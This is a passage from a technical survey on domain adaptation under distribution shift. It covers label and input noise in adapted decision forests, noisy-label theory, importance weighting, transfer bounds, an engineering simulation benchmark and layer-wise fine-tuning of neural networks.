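When labels flip at random, transforming the inputs cannot undo the shift, because the boundary between the classes has not moved. Segev and colleagues tested two noise tasks, one with a quarter of the labels flipped in the source and the other with a quarter flipped in the target. SER's error was 6.6% with the noisy source and 14.9% with the noisy target, while STRUT's was 18.8% and 23.4%.

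The inversion task serves as a rough noise-free control because both methods can correct the inversion by relabelling leaves. On this task, SER's error is 6.0% and STRUT's is 6.1%. Compared with this control, source noise adds 0.6 percentage points to SER's error and 12.7 to STRUT's, while target noise adds 8.9 and 17.3. Target noise is therefore worse for both methods, but source noise has little effect on SER. With a noisy target, STRUT's error is only slightly below the 25% error of a constant guess.

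### Errors measured on noisy labels

Suppose a classifier has an error of e on clean labels, and each test label then flips with probability q, whatever the input. The classifier disagrees with the noisy label if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label did not flip. Therefore

noisy error = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) = q + (1 − 2q)e.

With q = 0.25, the error measured on noisy labels is 25% plus half the error on clean labels, so the forests' errors below 25% on the noisy target imply that the test labels were clean. On noisy labels, SER's error would have been 32.5% instead of 14.9%, and STRUT's 36.7% instead of 23.4%.

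Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, use the same identity in reverse:

e = (noisy error − q) / (1 − 2q).

If every test label has the same probability q of being flipped, and q is below one half, a classifier with a lower noisy error also has a lower clean error. A bank with unreliable fraud labels can therefore still tell which of two models is better, but the noise shrinks the measured gap between their error rates to 1 − 2q times its clean value. At q = 0.25 the gap halves, and detecting it takes about four times as many test examples.

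### Spurious branches and wrong leaf labels

Noise in the source labels makes a tree too large. If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, it adds splits just to separate the flipped examples from their neighbours. When the target labels are clean, the target examples on both sides of these splits usually have the same label, so SER can replace the whole branch with one leaf, provided that it prunes when there is a tie.

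STRUT has to keep every split that a target example reaches. The spurious splits divide the 64 target examples into small groups, and the refitted thresholds may add boundaries where none are needed. Source noise also distorts the label proportions that STRUT stores at each node. A side that should be purely negative looks 25% positive, so divergence gain no longer gives a clean split the maximum score. This explanation is an inference from the two algorithms, because Segev and colleagues did not report tree sizes.

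Noise in the target raises error more than noise in the source because both methods replace the source's leaf labels, which were mostly right, with labels from the noisy target sample. About 16 of the 64 target labels are wrong, and SER can grow a new leaf around each of them. SER then keeps the new branches because its pruning step checks them against the same wrong labels, which they fit perfectly.

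The harm depends on how many target examples share a leaf. Suppose a leaf covers a region that is entirely positive. With three examples, the majority is wrong if at least two labels flip, which has a probability of

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%.

| Target examples in the leaf | Chance of a wrong majority at 25% noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 9 | 4.9% |

A tree that isolates a box with six thresholds has seven leaves. If 64 examples were spread evenly over them, each leaf would have about nine, and roughly one leaf in twenty would get the wrong label. A tree with 64 occupied leaves would have only one example in each, and one leaf in four would get the wrong label. Voting among the 50 trees helps because they group the examples differently, but only partly, because they all use the same flipped labels.

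Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, give a general bound. Let m be the difference between the shares of the two classes in a leaf before any labels flip. The majority is right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples in the leaf is at least

2 ln(1/δ) / (m²(1 − 2q)²).

For a pure leaf, 25% noise and δ = 5%, the bound requires 24 examples, although an exact calculation gives nine. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. In their simulations on a two-by-two checkerboard, trees with very small leaves were not robust even with 20,000 training examples, while trees with at least 50 examples per leaf coped with 30% noise.

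Noise is less of a problem for the choice of splits. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a tree that uses Gini impurity (a common alternative to entropy), uniform noise at rate q multiplies the gain of every split by (1 − 2q)², so the best split stays the best. Information gain, which STRUT uses, has no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which 40% noise reverses the order of two splits. They rarely saw this happen in simulations.

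### When more data can overcome label noise

The factor (1 − 2q)² also appears in Cannings and colleagues' analysis of k-nearest neighbours, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. Uniform noise divides the main variance term of the excess error by (1 − 2q)² and leaves the main bias term unchanged. At q = 0.25 the variance term is four times as large, so as a rule of thumb, four noisy labels are as useful as one clean label. The 320 noisy source labels would then be equivalent to about 80 clean ones, and the 64 noisy target labels to about 16, of which about four would lie inside the box.

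With enough data, many learners recover completely from label noise. Cannings and colleagues prove that if uniform noise affects fewer than half the labels, k-nearest neighbours still approaches the lowest possible error, provided k grows at a suitable rate. Under additional conditions, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel also approach the lowest possible error, and their guaranteed rate of convergence is the same as without noise.

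Linear discriminant analysis usually does not recover from label noise. It models each class as a bell-shaped distribution and estimates the centres and the class proportions from the labels. In one example from Cannings and colleagues, 10% of cases are positive and 30% of training labels are flipped. The share of positive labels rises to 34%, most of them false, and the estimated centres move towards each other. The best possible error is 7.0%, but according to their formula, the method's error levels off at 8.6% however much data it receives. Although the error rises only slightly, the share of positive cases it finds drops from 46% to 16%.

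Noise that affects one class more than the other also moves the best boundary. Suppose a bank records 40% of its frauds as honest but never records an honest transaction as fraud. A transaction with a 70% chance of being fraud then has only a 42% chance of being labelled fraud, so a model that fits the recorded labels perfectly will pass it as honest. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that weighting the two types of mistake differently corrects this. If p₊ is the probability that a positive label flips and p₋ the probability that a negative one does, a missed recorded positive should have weight (1 + p₊ − p₋)/2 and a false alarm (1 − p₊ + p₋)/2. For the bank, these weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

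They also offer a correction that works with any bounded loss function ℓ. For a prediction t and a noisy label y, the corrected loss is

[(1 − p₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − pᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − p₊ − p₋),

where pᵧ is the flip rate of label y and p₋ᵧ that of the opposite label. With zero-one loss and 25% uniform noise, agreeing with the noisy label costs −0.5 and disagreeing costs 1.5. A correct prediction therefore has an average loss of 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0, and a wrong one has an average loss of 1, just as with clean labels.

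Methods that correct the loss for label noise reached over 88% accuracy on clean labels after training on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. The proofs assume known flip rates, but in practice these are tuned by cross-validation. The correction removes the bias but widens the range of the losses from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 1.5]. It would therefore do little for an adaptation method with only 64 noisy labels, where the main problem is random variation.

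Some label noise can help a model learn. If 60% of cases with the same features are positive, annotators who always record the more likely class mislabel 40% of them, but their labels vary less than the true ones. Cannings and colleagues prove that k-nearest neighbours can learn faster from labels with this kind of error near the decision boundary than from the true labels.

### Noise in the inputs

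Label noise can affect any example, but input noise changes a fixed rule's predictions only near its decision boundaries. Suppose a perfect rule labels readings between 0.4 and 0.7 positive, and the target sensor adds uniform random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. The rule can misclassify a reading only if its true value is within 0.05 of a threshold. If true values are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the error at each threshold equals the average size of the noise, 0.025, so the total error is 5%.

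For a box in a cube, the error is roughly the box's surface area times the average size of the noise in each feature. A cube-shaped box that fills a quarter of the input cube has a surface area of 2.4, so the same noise would cause an error of about 6%, as long as the box is clear of the cube's walls.

In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) prove a bound that needs no geometry. Perturbing the inputs lowers accuracy by at most the share of cases whose true label changes plus the share whose predicted label changes. When only the measurement is noisy, the true labels stay the same, so the loss is at most the share of predictions that change. In the interval example, 5% of predictions change, and accuracy falls by exactly that amount.

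Adaptation can't remove this 5%. A noisy reading of exactly 0.4 is equally likely to come from either side of the threshold, so 0.4 is still the best cutoff, and fitting the model to more target labels would only produce the same rule.

Unlike noise in the target inputs, noise in the training inputs changes the rule that the learner fits. If an isolated positive strip is 0.02 wide and each reading can be off by up to 0.05, at most 20% of the examples at any reading near the strip come from inside it. The best rule for noisy readings labels all of these examples negative, so a source model trained on them would miss the strip even when the target sensor is exact.

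In linear regression, this blurring makes the slope too flat, an effect called attenuation. If the input has variance σ² and the noise has variance s², the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by σ²/(σ² + s²). The table shows the case where the output equals the true input, the input variance is 1, and the noise variance is 1/3.

| Source inputs | Target inputs | Slope from the source | Mean squared error on the target | After refitting to ample target data |
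|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Noisy | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | Exact | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 |

Input noise does more harm in the target than in the source. Refitting removes all the error caused by noisy source inputs but only a quarter of the error caused by noisy target inputs, because the target inputs are still noisy afterward.

*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) studied these three combinations in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk from measurements such as body weight. Researchers might develop a model with weights from a scale, and a clinic might then apply it to weights that patients report themselves. In the paper's simulations, such mismatches made the predicted risks inaccurate, sometimes so inaccurate that the model might no longer be clinically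 useful. A model developed with noisy measurements gives less extreme probabilities, as the flatter slope would suggest.

### Fine-tuning with noisy labels

Pretrained neural networks show a similar asymmetry. In *Good Enough?* (2025), Jaus, Marinov and colleagues trained networks to outline organs in medical scans, replacing the original labels with the output of seven other models. On the largest dataset, the best of these labels had an average overlap of 90.6 out of 100 with the original outlines, and the worst had 39.4.

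Jaus and colleagues found that label quality strongly affected accuracy when they used the trained networks directly, but hardly mattered when they first fine-tuned the networks on clean labels from another dataset. After fine-tuning, even networks pretrained on the worst labels did significantly better than networks without pretraining, and about as well as those pretrained on much better labels. They suggest that pretraining transfers general structure rather than precise outlines. However, the fine-tuning was as long as the pretraining, so a short adaptation to a handful of scans might not compensate as well for poor labels.

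Noise in the fine-tuning data is more harmful than noise in the source data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares wrong labels with errors in the input text, using three language models and clean test data. The text errors were either typos in about 10% of words or grammatical errors at a rate of about 15%. The table gives scores out of 100 at the highest noise setting, 40%.

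| Task | Model | Clean data | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Question answering | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Question answering | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

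A flipped label is a more severe error than a few typos in a review, which leave it readable. Some results also look unstable. Llama-2's question-answering score was 52.2 with 30% wrong labels but 73.9 with 40%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can be large. The general pattern is still clear, because wrong labels lowered the score in all six rows and input errors rarely did much harm.

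Training fewer weights might limit how much noise a model can memorise. The paper cites Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), who found that methods that train fewer weights generally tolerate label noise better than full fine-tuning. Its own check does not support this. With 40% wrong labels, GPT-2 scored 75.5 on sentiment when all its weights were trained and 73.9 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

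Stopping training early is another option. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network mathematically and finds two stages of training. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples and learns a pattern that generalises. Later it memorises the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new data falls. Stopping between the stages keeps the useful pattern, but choosing when to stop requires held-out labels, which are scarce when the target sample is small.

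Unlabelled target inputs can also help, because flipping labels doesn't change the inputs. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) pretrained image networks on the target images without labels, then trained them on the same images with noisy labels. These networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch at every noise rate. They performed similarly to networks pretrained on large general image collections at low noise, and substantially better at high noise.

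## What happens when a region of the input space grows or shrinks?

A region of the input space can grow in two ways. If a bank widens its definition of fraud, more of the same transactions count as positive, so the labelled region grows while the inputs stay as they were. If the bank starts serving large companies, whose payments are bigger than any in the source data, the support of the input distribution grows. The expanding and shrinking tasks in the cube change the labelled region, not the support.

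### The labelled region changes

When the positive box halves in volume, SER has a lower error than STRUT (3.7% versus 7.1%), but when the box doubles, SER has the higher error (15.4% versus 10.7%). Segev and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The location of the changed labels may explain it if the smaller box lies inside the larger one, which they don't state.

After shrinking, the disagreement region is the outer part of the old box. It fills 12.5% of the cube, so it contains about 8 of the 64 target examples. A source tree that isolates the box with six thresholds has one positive leaf, which receives all 8 of these examples and about 8 that are still positive. SER grows a new subtree at this leaf, which needs six more thresholds. The other three quarters of the cube, with 48 examples, is covered by the six negative leaves. Every label there is still correct, and SER does not change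 them.

After the box expands, the disagreement region fills 25% of the input space and contains about 16 target examples. They surround the old box, so the tree divides them among its six outer leaves. Suppose the box is a cube in the middle of the input space and its sides grow from 0.63 to 0.79. The tree first cuts off the two slabs beyond the old box on the first axis, then those on the second, then those on the third. To isolate the new positives, SER needs five new thresholds in each of the first two leaves, three in each of the next two, and one in each of the last two. That makes 18 thresholds, three times as many as after shrinking, and SER has only two or three positive examples in each leaf from which to set them.

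STRUT can fit the larger box by moving six thresholds outwards, using about 32 positives to place them. If the box shrinks instead, STRUT has only about 8 positives to use. It also discards the old thresholds, which would still be useful because everything beyond them is still negative.

The errors are consistent with this account. The learner that fits the smallest box around the target positives, used earlier for comparison, has an error of about 7% after shrinking and 9% after expansion. STRUT's errors are close to these, as expected for a method that keeps the source tree's features but not its thresholds. SER's error is much lower than this learner's after shrinking and much higher after expansion.

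All of this is inferred from how the algorithms work, since Segev and colleagues published neither the adapted trees nor a breakdown of the trees' mistakes. A rerun could check whether most of SER's mistakes after expansion are missed positives outside the old box, as they should be if the inference is right. It could also move only one side of the box outwards. All the new positives would then reach a single outer leaf, and SER's disadvantage should shrink.

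### The inputs cover a smaller region

Suppose that P(y|x) stays the same and the target inputs come from only part of the source's range. The source data include examples from everywhere in the target region, and their labels are still correct. If the source model does worse there than a model built for that region, it is because the source model also had to fit the rest of the range.

Limited capacity is one reason a transferred model can have a larger error on a smaller region than a model refitted to that region, as in the earlier case of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line that best fits y = x² between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. If the target inputs run only from 0 to 0.5, the error of this line is still 0.0056, but a line refitted to that range has an error of 0.00035, one sixteenth as much.

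The other drawback is that only some of the source examples fall in the target region. If 320 source examples are spread evenly over a cube and the target region is a smaller cube in one corner, half as wide, only about 40 of them lie inside it.

Importance weighting, which weights each source example by w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), deals with the first cost. Under covariate shift, and if the source's support contains the target's,

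E_T[loss] = E_S[w(x) · loss].

In the corner example, the weight is 8 inside the corner and 0 elsewhere, so minimising the weighted loss fits the model to only the 40 examples in the corner. The model can then use all its capacity on the corner, but the weighting adds no data.

The effective sample size measures how much data remains after weighting. If each example's loss has the same variance s², the weighted average has variance s²Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of m examples has variance s²/m. The two are equal when

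m = (Σw)² / Σw².

For the corner this gives 40, as it should. With ten features instead of three, halving every range would leave about one example in a thousand.

Importance weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when neither distribution has a sharp edge. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the source, and its mean is μ standard deviations higher in the target. Then n source examples have an effective sample size of about n·exp(−μ²).

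| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Effective size of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

The source and target have the same support in every row, so the identity above always holds. But when the mean shifts by three standard deviations, the estimate depends on about one example. Spreading out the target can also make the estimate unreliable, because the weights have infinite variance if the target has the same mean as the source but at least twice its variance.

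Importance weighting needs the source data, so a bank that has only the trained model cannot use this method. The company that built the model could use it if the bank were allowed to send the company some unlabelled transactions.

### The inputs cover a larger region

Source data do not determine the labels outside the source support. Any number of labelling functions can agree inside it but differ outside, and a model's predictions outside the support depend on its functional form.

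A decision tree's prediction stays constant beyond its outermost threshold because every input there reaches the same leaf as inputs near the edge of the source data. The same is true of a forest. For example, if a positive box touches the wall of the cube, a tree needs no threshold on that side and will label everything beyond the wall positive.

A network with ReLU units, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Along any straight line, its output eventually becomes linear. A classifier converts this output to a probability, so unless the slope is zero, the network becomes most confident far from the data, where the probability approaches 0 or 1.

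A Gaussian process predicts from the source outputs at similar inputs. With the usual Gaussian kernel, similarity falls towards zero with distance. Far from the source inputs, the prediction therefore returns to a default value that the user sets in advance, and the estimated uncertainty rises to its level before the model received any data.

This example again uses y = x², with source inputs between 0 and 1. The table shows each model's prediction at x = 2, assuming that every model fits the source almost perfectly, that the network has no bends beyond 1, and that the Gaussian process has a default of zero and a short range of similarity.

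| Model | Prediction at x = 2 | What would make it right |
|---|---|---|
| Tree or forest | About 1 | The output levels off at the edge |
| ReLU network | About 3 | The output continues at its last slope |
| Gaussian process | About 0, with high uncertainty | The output returns to its default |

If the curve continues as before, the true value is 4 and all three are wrong. But if the values come from a sensor that saturates at 1, the tree is right. Deciding which model to trust requires target labels or knowledge of the problem, although the Gaussian process at least reports high uncertainty.

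### A bound on the target error

The second theorem of Ben-David and colleagues covers both kinds of change. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it states that for every model h in a class of models,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares the source and target input distributions. Any two models in the class disagree on some set of inputs. The source and target may give that set different probabilities, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can reach, so it is large when no model works well in both domains.

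In the box tasks, the inputs are uniform over the same cube in both domains, so every set has the same probability in each, d is zero, and the whole loss must come from λ. Any model is wrong in exactly one of the two domains on each input in the disagreement region, so its two errors sum to at least P_T(D). The source rule reaches this minimum, with no error on the source and P_T(D) on the target, so λ is 25% for the expanding box, 12.5% for the shrinking one and 100% for inversion. For a perfect source model, the bound equals the source-only error.

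Estimating the divergence d doesn't require target labels, but estimating λ does. To estimate d, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the divergence. On the box tasks, such a classifier could do no better than chance, even on inversion, where the source model gets every label wrong.

According to Ben-David and colleagues' bound, source data stop being useful to a learner that has kept them once it has roughly V/A² labelled target examples. V is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, a measure of its flexibility, and A is ½d + λ. In an illustration based on product reviews, V is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so the limit is about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that, the weighting that minimises the bound gives the source reviews no weight, even if their supply is unlimited.

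For a learner that fits a single box in three dimensions, V is 6, so the limit is 96 target examples for the expanding box and 384 for the shrinking one. These numbers are very rough because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms, but their ratio shows that halving the disagreement region quadruples the number of target examples up to which the source data is useful.

### How many target examples is a source example worth?

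The divergence d is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a region that grows from one that shrinks. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, propose a measure that can. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around a target input x, and let R be the diameter of the input space. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which some positive constant C satisfies

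P_S(B(x, r)) ≥ C · (r/R)^γ · P_T(B(x, r))

for essentially all target inputs and all radii up to R. It measures how quickly the source data thin out, compared with the target data, as one zooms in on a target input.

If inputs are uniformly distributed over a region and the region shrinks, the ratio of the two densities is constant on the target and γ is 0. If the source density near some point is proportional to the distance from that point, and the target density stays above zero there, γ is 1. If the source fills a cube and the target is a flat sheet inside it, γ is the difference between their dimensions, which is also 1. γ is infinite whenever part of the target's support lies outside the source's, as when the source is the sheet and the target is the cube.

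Kpotufe and Martinet assume covariate shift and derive the best rate at which any learner's excess error (its error above the lowest possible) can fall in the worst case. For target inputs spread fairly evenly over d dimensions, the rate is

(n_S^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_T)^(−(β + 1)/d₀), where d₀ = 2 + d/α.

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples, α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of P(y|x), and β is larger when fewer inputs have nearly even odds of either label. The first term in the brackets acts as the number of target examples equivalent to the source sample. With three features and α = 1, this term is n_S^(5/(5 + γ)).

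| Transfer exponent γ | Worth of 10,000 source examples, in target examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 720 |
| 5 | 100 |
| Infinite | 1 |

These figures ignore constants, which can matter a lot. In the corner example γ is 0, so the table gives source and target examples equal value, although only one source example in eight comes from the corner. Unlike the exponent, the effective sample size accounts for how few source examples come from there.

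The exponent γ is also a crude measure when the support grows. If 1% of target inputs fall outside the source's support, γ is infinite, just as it is when the two supports do not overlap. But mistakes on those inputs can add at most one percentage point to the error. Kpotufe and Martinet add a separate term to the rate for such cases.

Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound applies even to a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled data cannot improve the rate. Such data can still show which target inputs are worth labelling. Kpotufe and Martinet extend an earlier method that requests the label of a target input only if fewer than half of its nearest neighbours already have labels. When the support grows, the method mainly requests labels in the new part.

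Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, derive a similar exchange rate for concept shift. They assume that the inputs have nearly the same distribution in both domains and that P(y|x) may change, but that the more likely label of each input stays the same. Let η_S(x) and η_T(x) be the probabilities that x is positive in the source and in the target. Their exponent ρ (they also call it γ) satisfies

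|η_S(x) − ½| ≥ C · |η_T(x) − ½|^ρ.

With three features and P(y|x) as smooth as the theory allows, n_S source examples are worth about n_S^(5/(2ρ + 3)) target examples. If ρ is 1, as when label noise flips every label with the same probability, each source example is worth a fixed fraction of a target example. If ρ is below 1, the source labels are much clearer where the target labels are close to even odds, and a source example can be worth more than a target example. In *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, Liu, Li and Shang (2020) extend the analysis to cases where the source distribution is also smooth, and find that the rate depends on the relative smoothness of the two distributions.

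The expanding and shrinking boxes violate Cai and Wei's assumption, because the more likely label changes throughout the disagreement region. More source data would only make a learner more confident in the wrong label there. *Adaptive transfer learning* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) drops the assumption. It lets the relation between source and target labels vary across the input space, so that the best boundary can move, and derives the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm that achieves this rate uses a decision tree to calibrate nearest-neighbour votes locally. This setting is closer to the box tasks, where the source labels are reliable in most of the cube and wrong in one part.

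### Moving the target back into the source's range

If the target lies outside the source's support, another option is to map the target inputs back inside it. *Flexible Transfer Learning under Support and Model Shift* (Wang and Schneider, 2014) does this for regression and also allows P(y|x) to change. The method maps each target input x to W(x)·x + B(x), where W and B vary smoothly with x, and a Gaussian process trained on the source predicts the output there. It also rescales and shifts the target outputs, and it chooses all these transformations so that the predictions match the few known target labels.

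The synthetic source has 80 inputs from a standard normal distribution, with outputs sin(2x + 1) plus a little noise. The target inputs lie around 4 to 5, and their outputs follow the same sine curve, compressed to half its width and raised by 2. In the plotted example, the two domains don't overlap in either inputs or outputs. With five target labels, the method recovered the target curve almost perfectly.

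Kernel mean matching, a form of importance weighting, had a mean squared error of at least 2.25 on this problem, even with the data centred and rescaled. Always predicting the target's average would give an error of at most 1. The method assumes that P(y|x) has not changed and that the source's support contains the target's, and both assumptions fail here.

The good result depends on the target curve being a stretched and shifted copy of the source curve. Wang and Schneider next tested the method in a vineyard, where that can't be guaranteed. They predicted yield from photographs of vines, transferring from one grape variety to another. The table gives the root-mean-square error.

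| Labelled target images | Mapped to the source | Target data only | Source and target data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,197 | 1,479 | 2,094 |
| 10 | 1,046 | 1,323 | 1,939 |
| 20 | 985 | 1,086 | 1,832 |
| 30 | 960 | 937 | 1,663 |
| 70 | 860 | 804 | 1,399 |

At every sample size, pooling the two varieties without mapping was worse than ignoring the source, which is negative transfer. Mapping had a statistically significant lead over all the other methods with 5 and 10 labelled images, but that lead disappeared with 30.

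### Graded shifts in engineering simulations

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the inputs move out of the source's range by increasing amounts. The researchers train neural networks to replace slow engineering simulations in four tasks: rolling hot metal slabs, forming sheet metal, designing the rotor of an electric motor, and designing a heatsink. Each simulation depends only on its input parameters, such as the thickness and temperature of a slab. For each task, the researchers divide the range of the most influential parameter into separate source and target parts, with easy, medium and hard versions.

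To check the grading, they measured how easily a classifier can tell source outputs from target outputs. This measure is Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, applied to the simulated fields instead of the inputs. It ranges from about 0 when the domains are indistinguishable to 2 when they are perfectly separable.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
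| Sheet metal forming | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Heatsink | 0.77 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Hot rolling | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.79 |

The main results are for the medium shifts. The next table shows normalised errors before any adaptation for two of the networks, a transformer called Transolver and an older design called PointNet, which combines a summary of the whole object with information about each point.

| Task | Transolver, source / target | PointNet, source / target |
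|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.027 / 0.940 | 0.035 / 0.305 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 / 0.072 | 0.104 / 0.152 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 / 0.057 | 0.188 / 0.266 |
| Heatsink | 0.225 / 0.560 | 0.428 / 0.490 |

The source and target ranges do not overlap in any of these four tasks, so the transfer exponent is always infinite. Yet Transolver's error rises about 35-fold on hot rolling and does not rise at all on the motor. A low error is no longer guaranteed outside the source range, but predictions can still be accurate if the outputs change little there or continue in the way the network happens to extrapolate.

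Transolver has a lower source error than PointNet on all four tasks. It also has a lower target error on the two tasks with the smaller divergences, but PointNet has the lower target error on the other two. A low error within the original range therefore does not reliably predict which network will extrapolate better.

Setinek and colleagues then adapted the networks using the target parameters but no target simulations, which would have served as labels. They added a term to the training loss that pushed the internal representations of source and target parameters to be similar. They report that this lowered the average target error on every task.

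The average errors of adapted and unadapted networks do not seem to be comparable. On hot rolling, adaptation reduced the average target error of GraphSAGE, a third network, by 24%, from 0.262 to 0.199, but it reduced the errors in the six separate output fields, such as stress and temperature, by only 3% to 14%. Each of the six reductions is smaller than the standard deviation of the unadapted network's error over four training runs. Another adapted version of GraphSAGE has a lower average source error than the unadapted network, 0.021 compared with 0.025, although its error is no lower in any of the six fields. The real benefit on hot rolling is therefore probably smaller than the headline figure.

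Adaptation can also do harm if the extra term has the wrong strength, and the right strength is hard to choose without target labels. Two of the selection rules in the benchmark estimate the target error by importance weighting. Since the parameter ranges do not overlap, the true weight of every source example is zero, and the identity that justifies the method does not hold. The rules still produce an estimate because they use estimated weights. In one combination on hot rolling, one of these rules selected versions of GraphSAGE with an average stress error of 190.6 megapascals on the target, compared with 15.7 without adaptation. Choosing the version with the lowest source error worked about as well as the weighted rules, and gave the best result for all three networks on the motor task.

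Adaptation can also lower a model's average error while raising its error on a quantity that matters to an engineer. In sheet metal forming, adapting Transolver lowered its average target error but raised its relative error for the stress through the middle of the sheet from about 0.03 to 0.13.

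## Does the best way to adapt a neural network depend on the kind of shift?

SER adapts a forest by changing the branches of its trees, and STRUT does so by changing their thresholds. A neural network is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and one can retrain any layer on the target sample.

Full fine-tuning retrains every weight, starting from the values learned on the source. Linear probing freezes every layer except the last and fits a new linear classifier to the frozen layers' features. Parameter-efficient tuning trains a small set of weights, either existing or newly added. Its best-known form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a d × k weight matrix W and adds a product BA to it, where B is d × r, A is r × k and r is small. If d and k are 384 and r is 8, B and A together have 6,144 entries, compared with 147,456 in W.

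Training more weights lets the network fit a wider range of changes, but it also makes it easier to overfit a small sample and to lose what the network learned before.

### Matching the layer to the shift

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that the right layers to train depend on the kind of shift. They fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, with the rest frozen, and compared the results with fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives target accuracy on one dataset for each kind of shift.

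| Shift | No adaptation | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8%, first block |
| New subgroups of the same classes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2%, a middle block |
| Changed labels (CIFAR-Flip) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8%, last layer |

In CIFAR-Flip, the ten classes swap labels in pairs, so the unadapted network is always wrong, as with the inversion in the box. All its features are still useful, and only the last step, from features to labels, has to change. Full fine-tuning falls furthest behind here, by almost 8 points.

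Finding the best block takes one training run per block and some held-out target labels. Lee and colleagues also tried an automatic rule that gives a higher learning rate to weights whose gradient is large relative to their size. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7%.

They then tested two naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land from different regions and years.

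| Layers trained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer only | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |

The embedding layer, the first in this network, turns patches of the image into vectors. Training only this layer works best on Camelyon17 and achieves almost nothing on FMoW, while training only the last three layers shows the reverse pattern. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly in lighting, which early layers can correct, and that the regions in FMoW differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers represent. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not measure what differs between the hospitals or regions.

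A network with two layers shows why the location matters. Let its output be

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx),

where B is the first layer, v is the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that it fits the source perfectly and each target input is Ax instead of x, where A is an invertible matrix and the outputs are unchanged. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ corrects the shift, because BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx. This is the same correction as transforming the inputs before they enter a forest, but the network can absorb it into its own weights.

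Changing only v may not help. If the source output depends on feature 1 alone, B can ignore feature 2. If A then swaps the two features and they are independent, the hidden units contain no information about the output, so no choice of v can recover it.

If the inputs stay the same and every output is multiplied by t, replacing the last-layer weights v with tv is enough. Multiplying B by t works equally well when t is positive, but changing B can fail when t is negative, because a network whose last-layer weights are all positive never gives a negative output.

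Full fine-tuning can make any of these corrections, so its disadvantage must come from the limited target data. Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can do worse than training the first layer alone, even in a network without φ. For example, suppose the network is f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the true output is x₁ + x₂. In the source data, x₂ is always zero, and training ends with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The target uses both features, but the few labelled target examples happen to have x₁ = 0.

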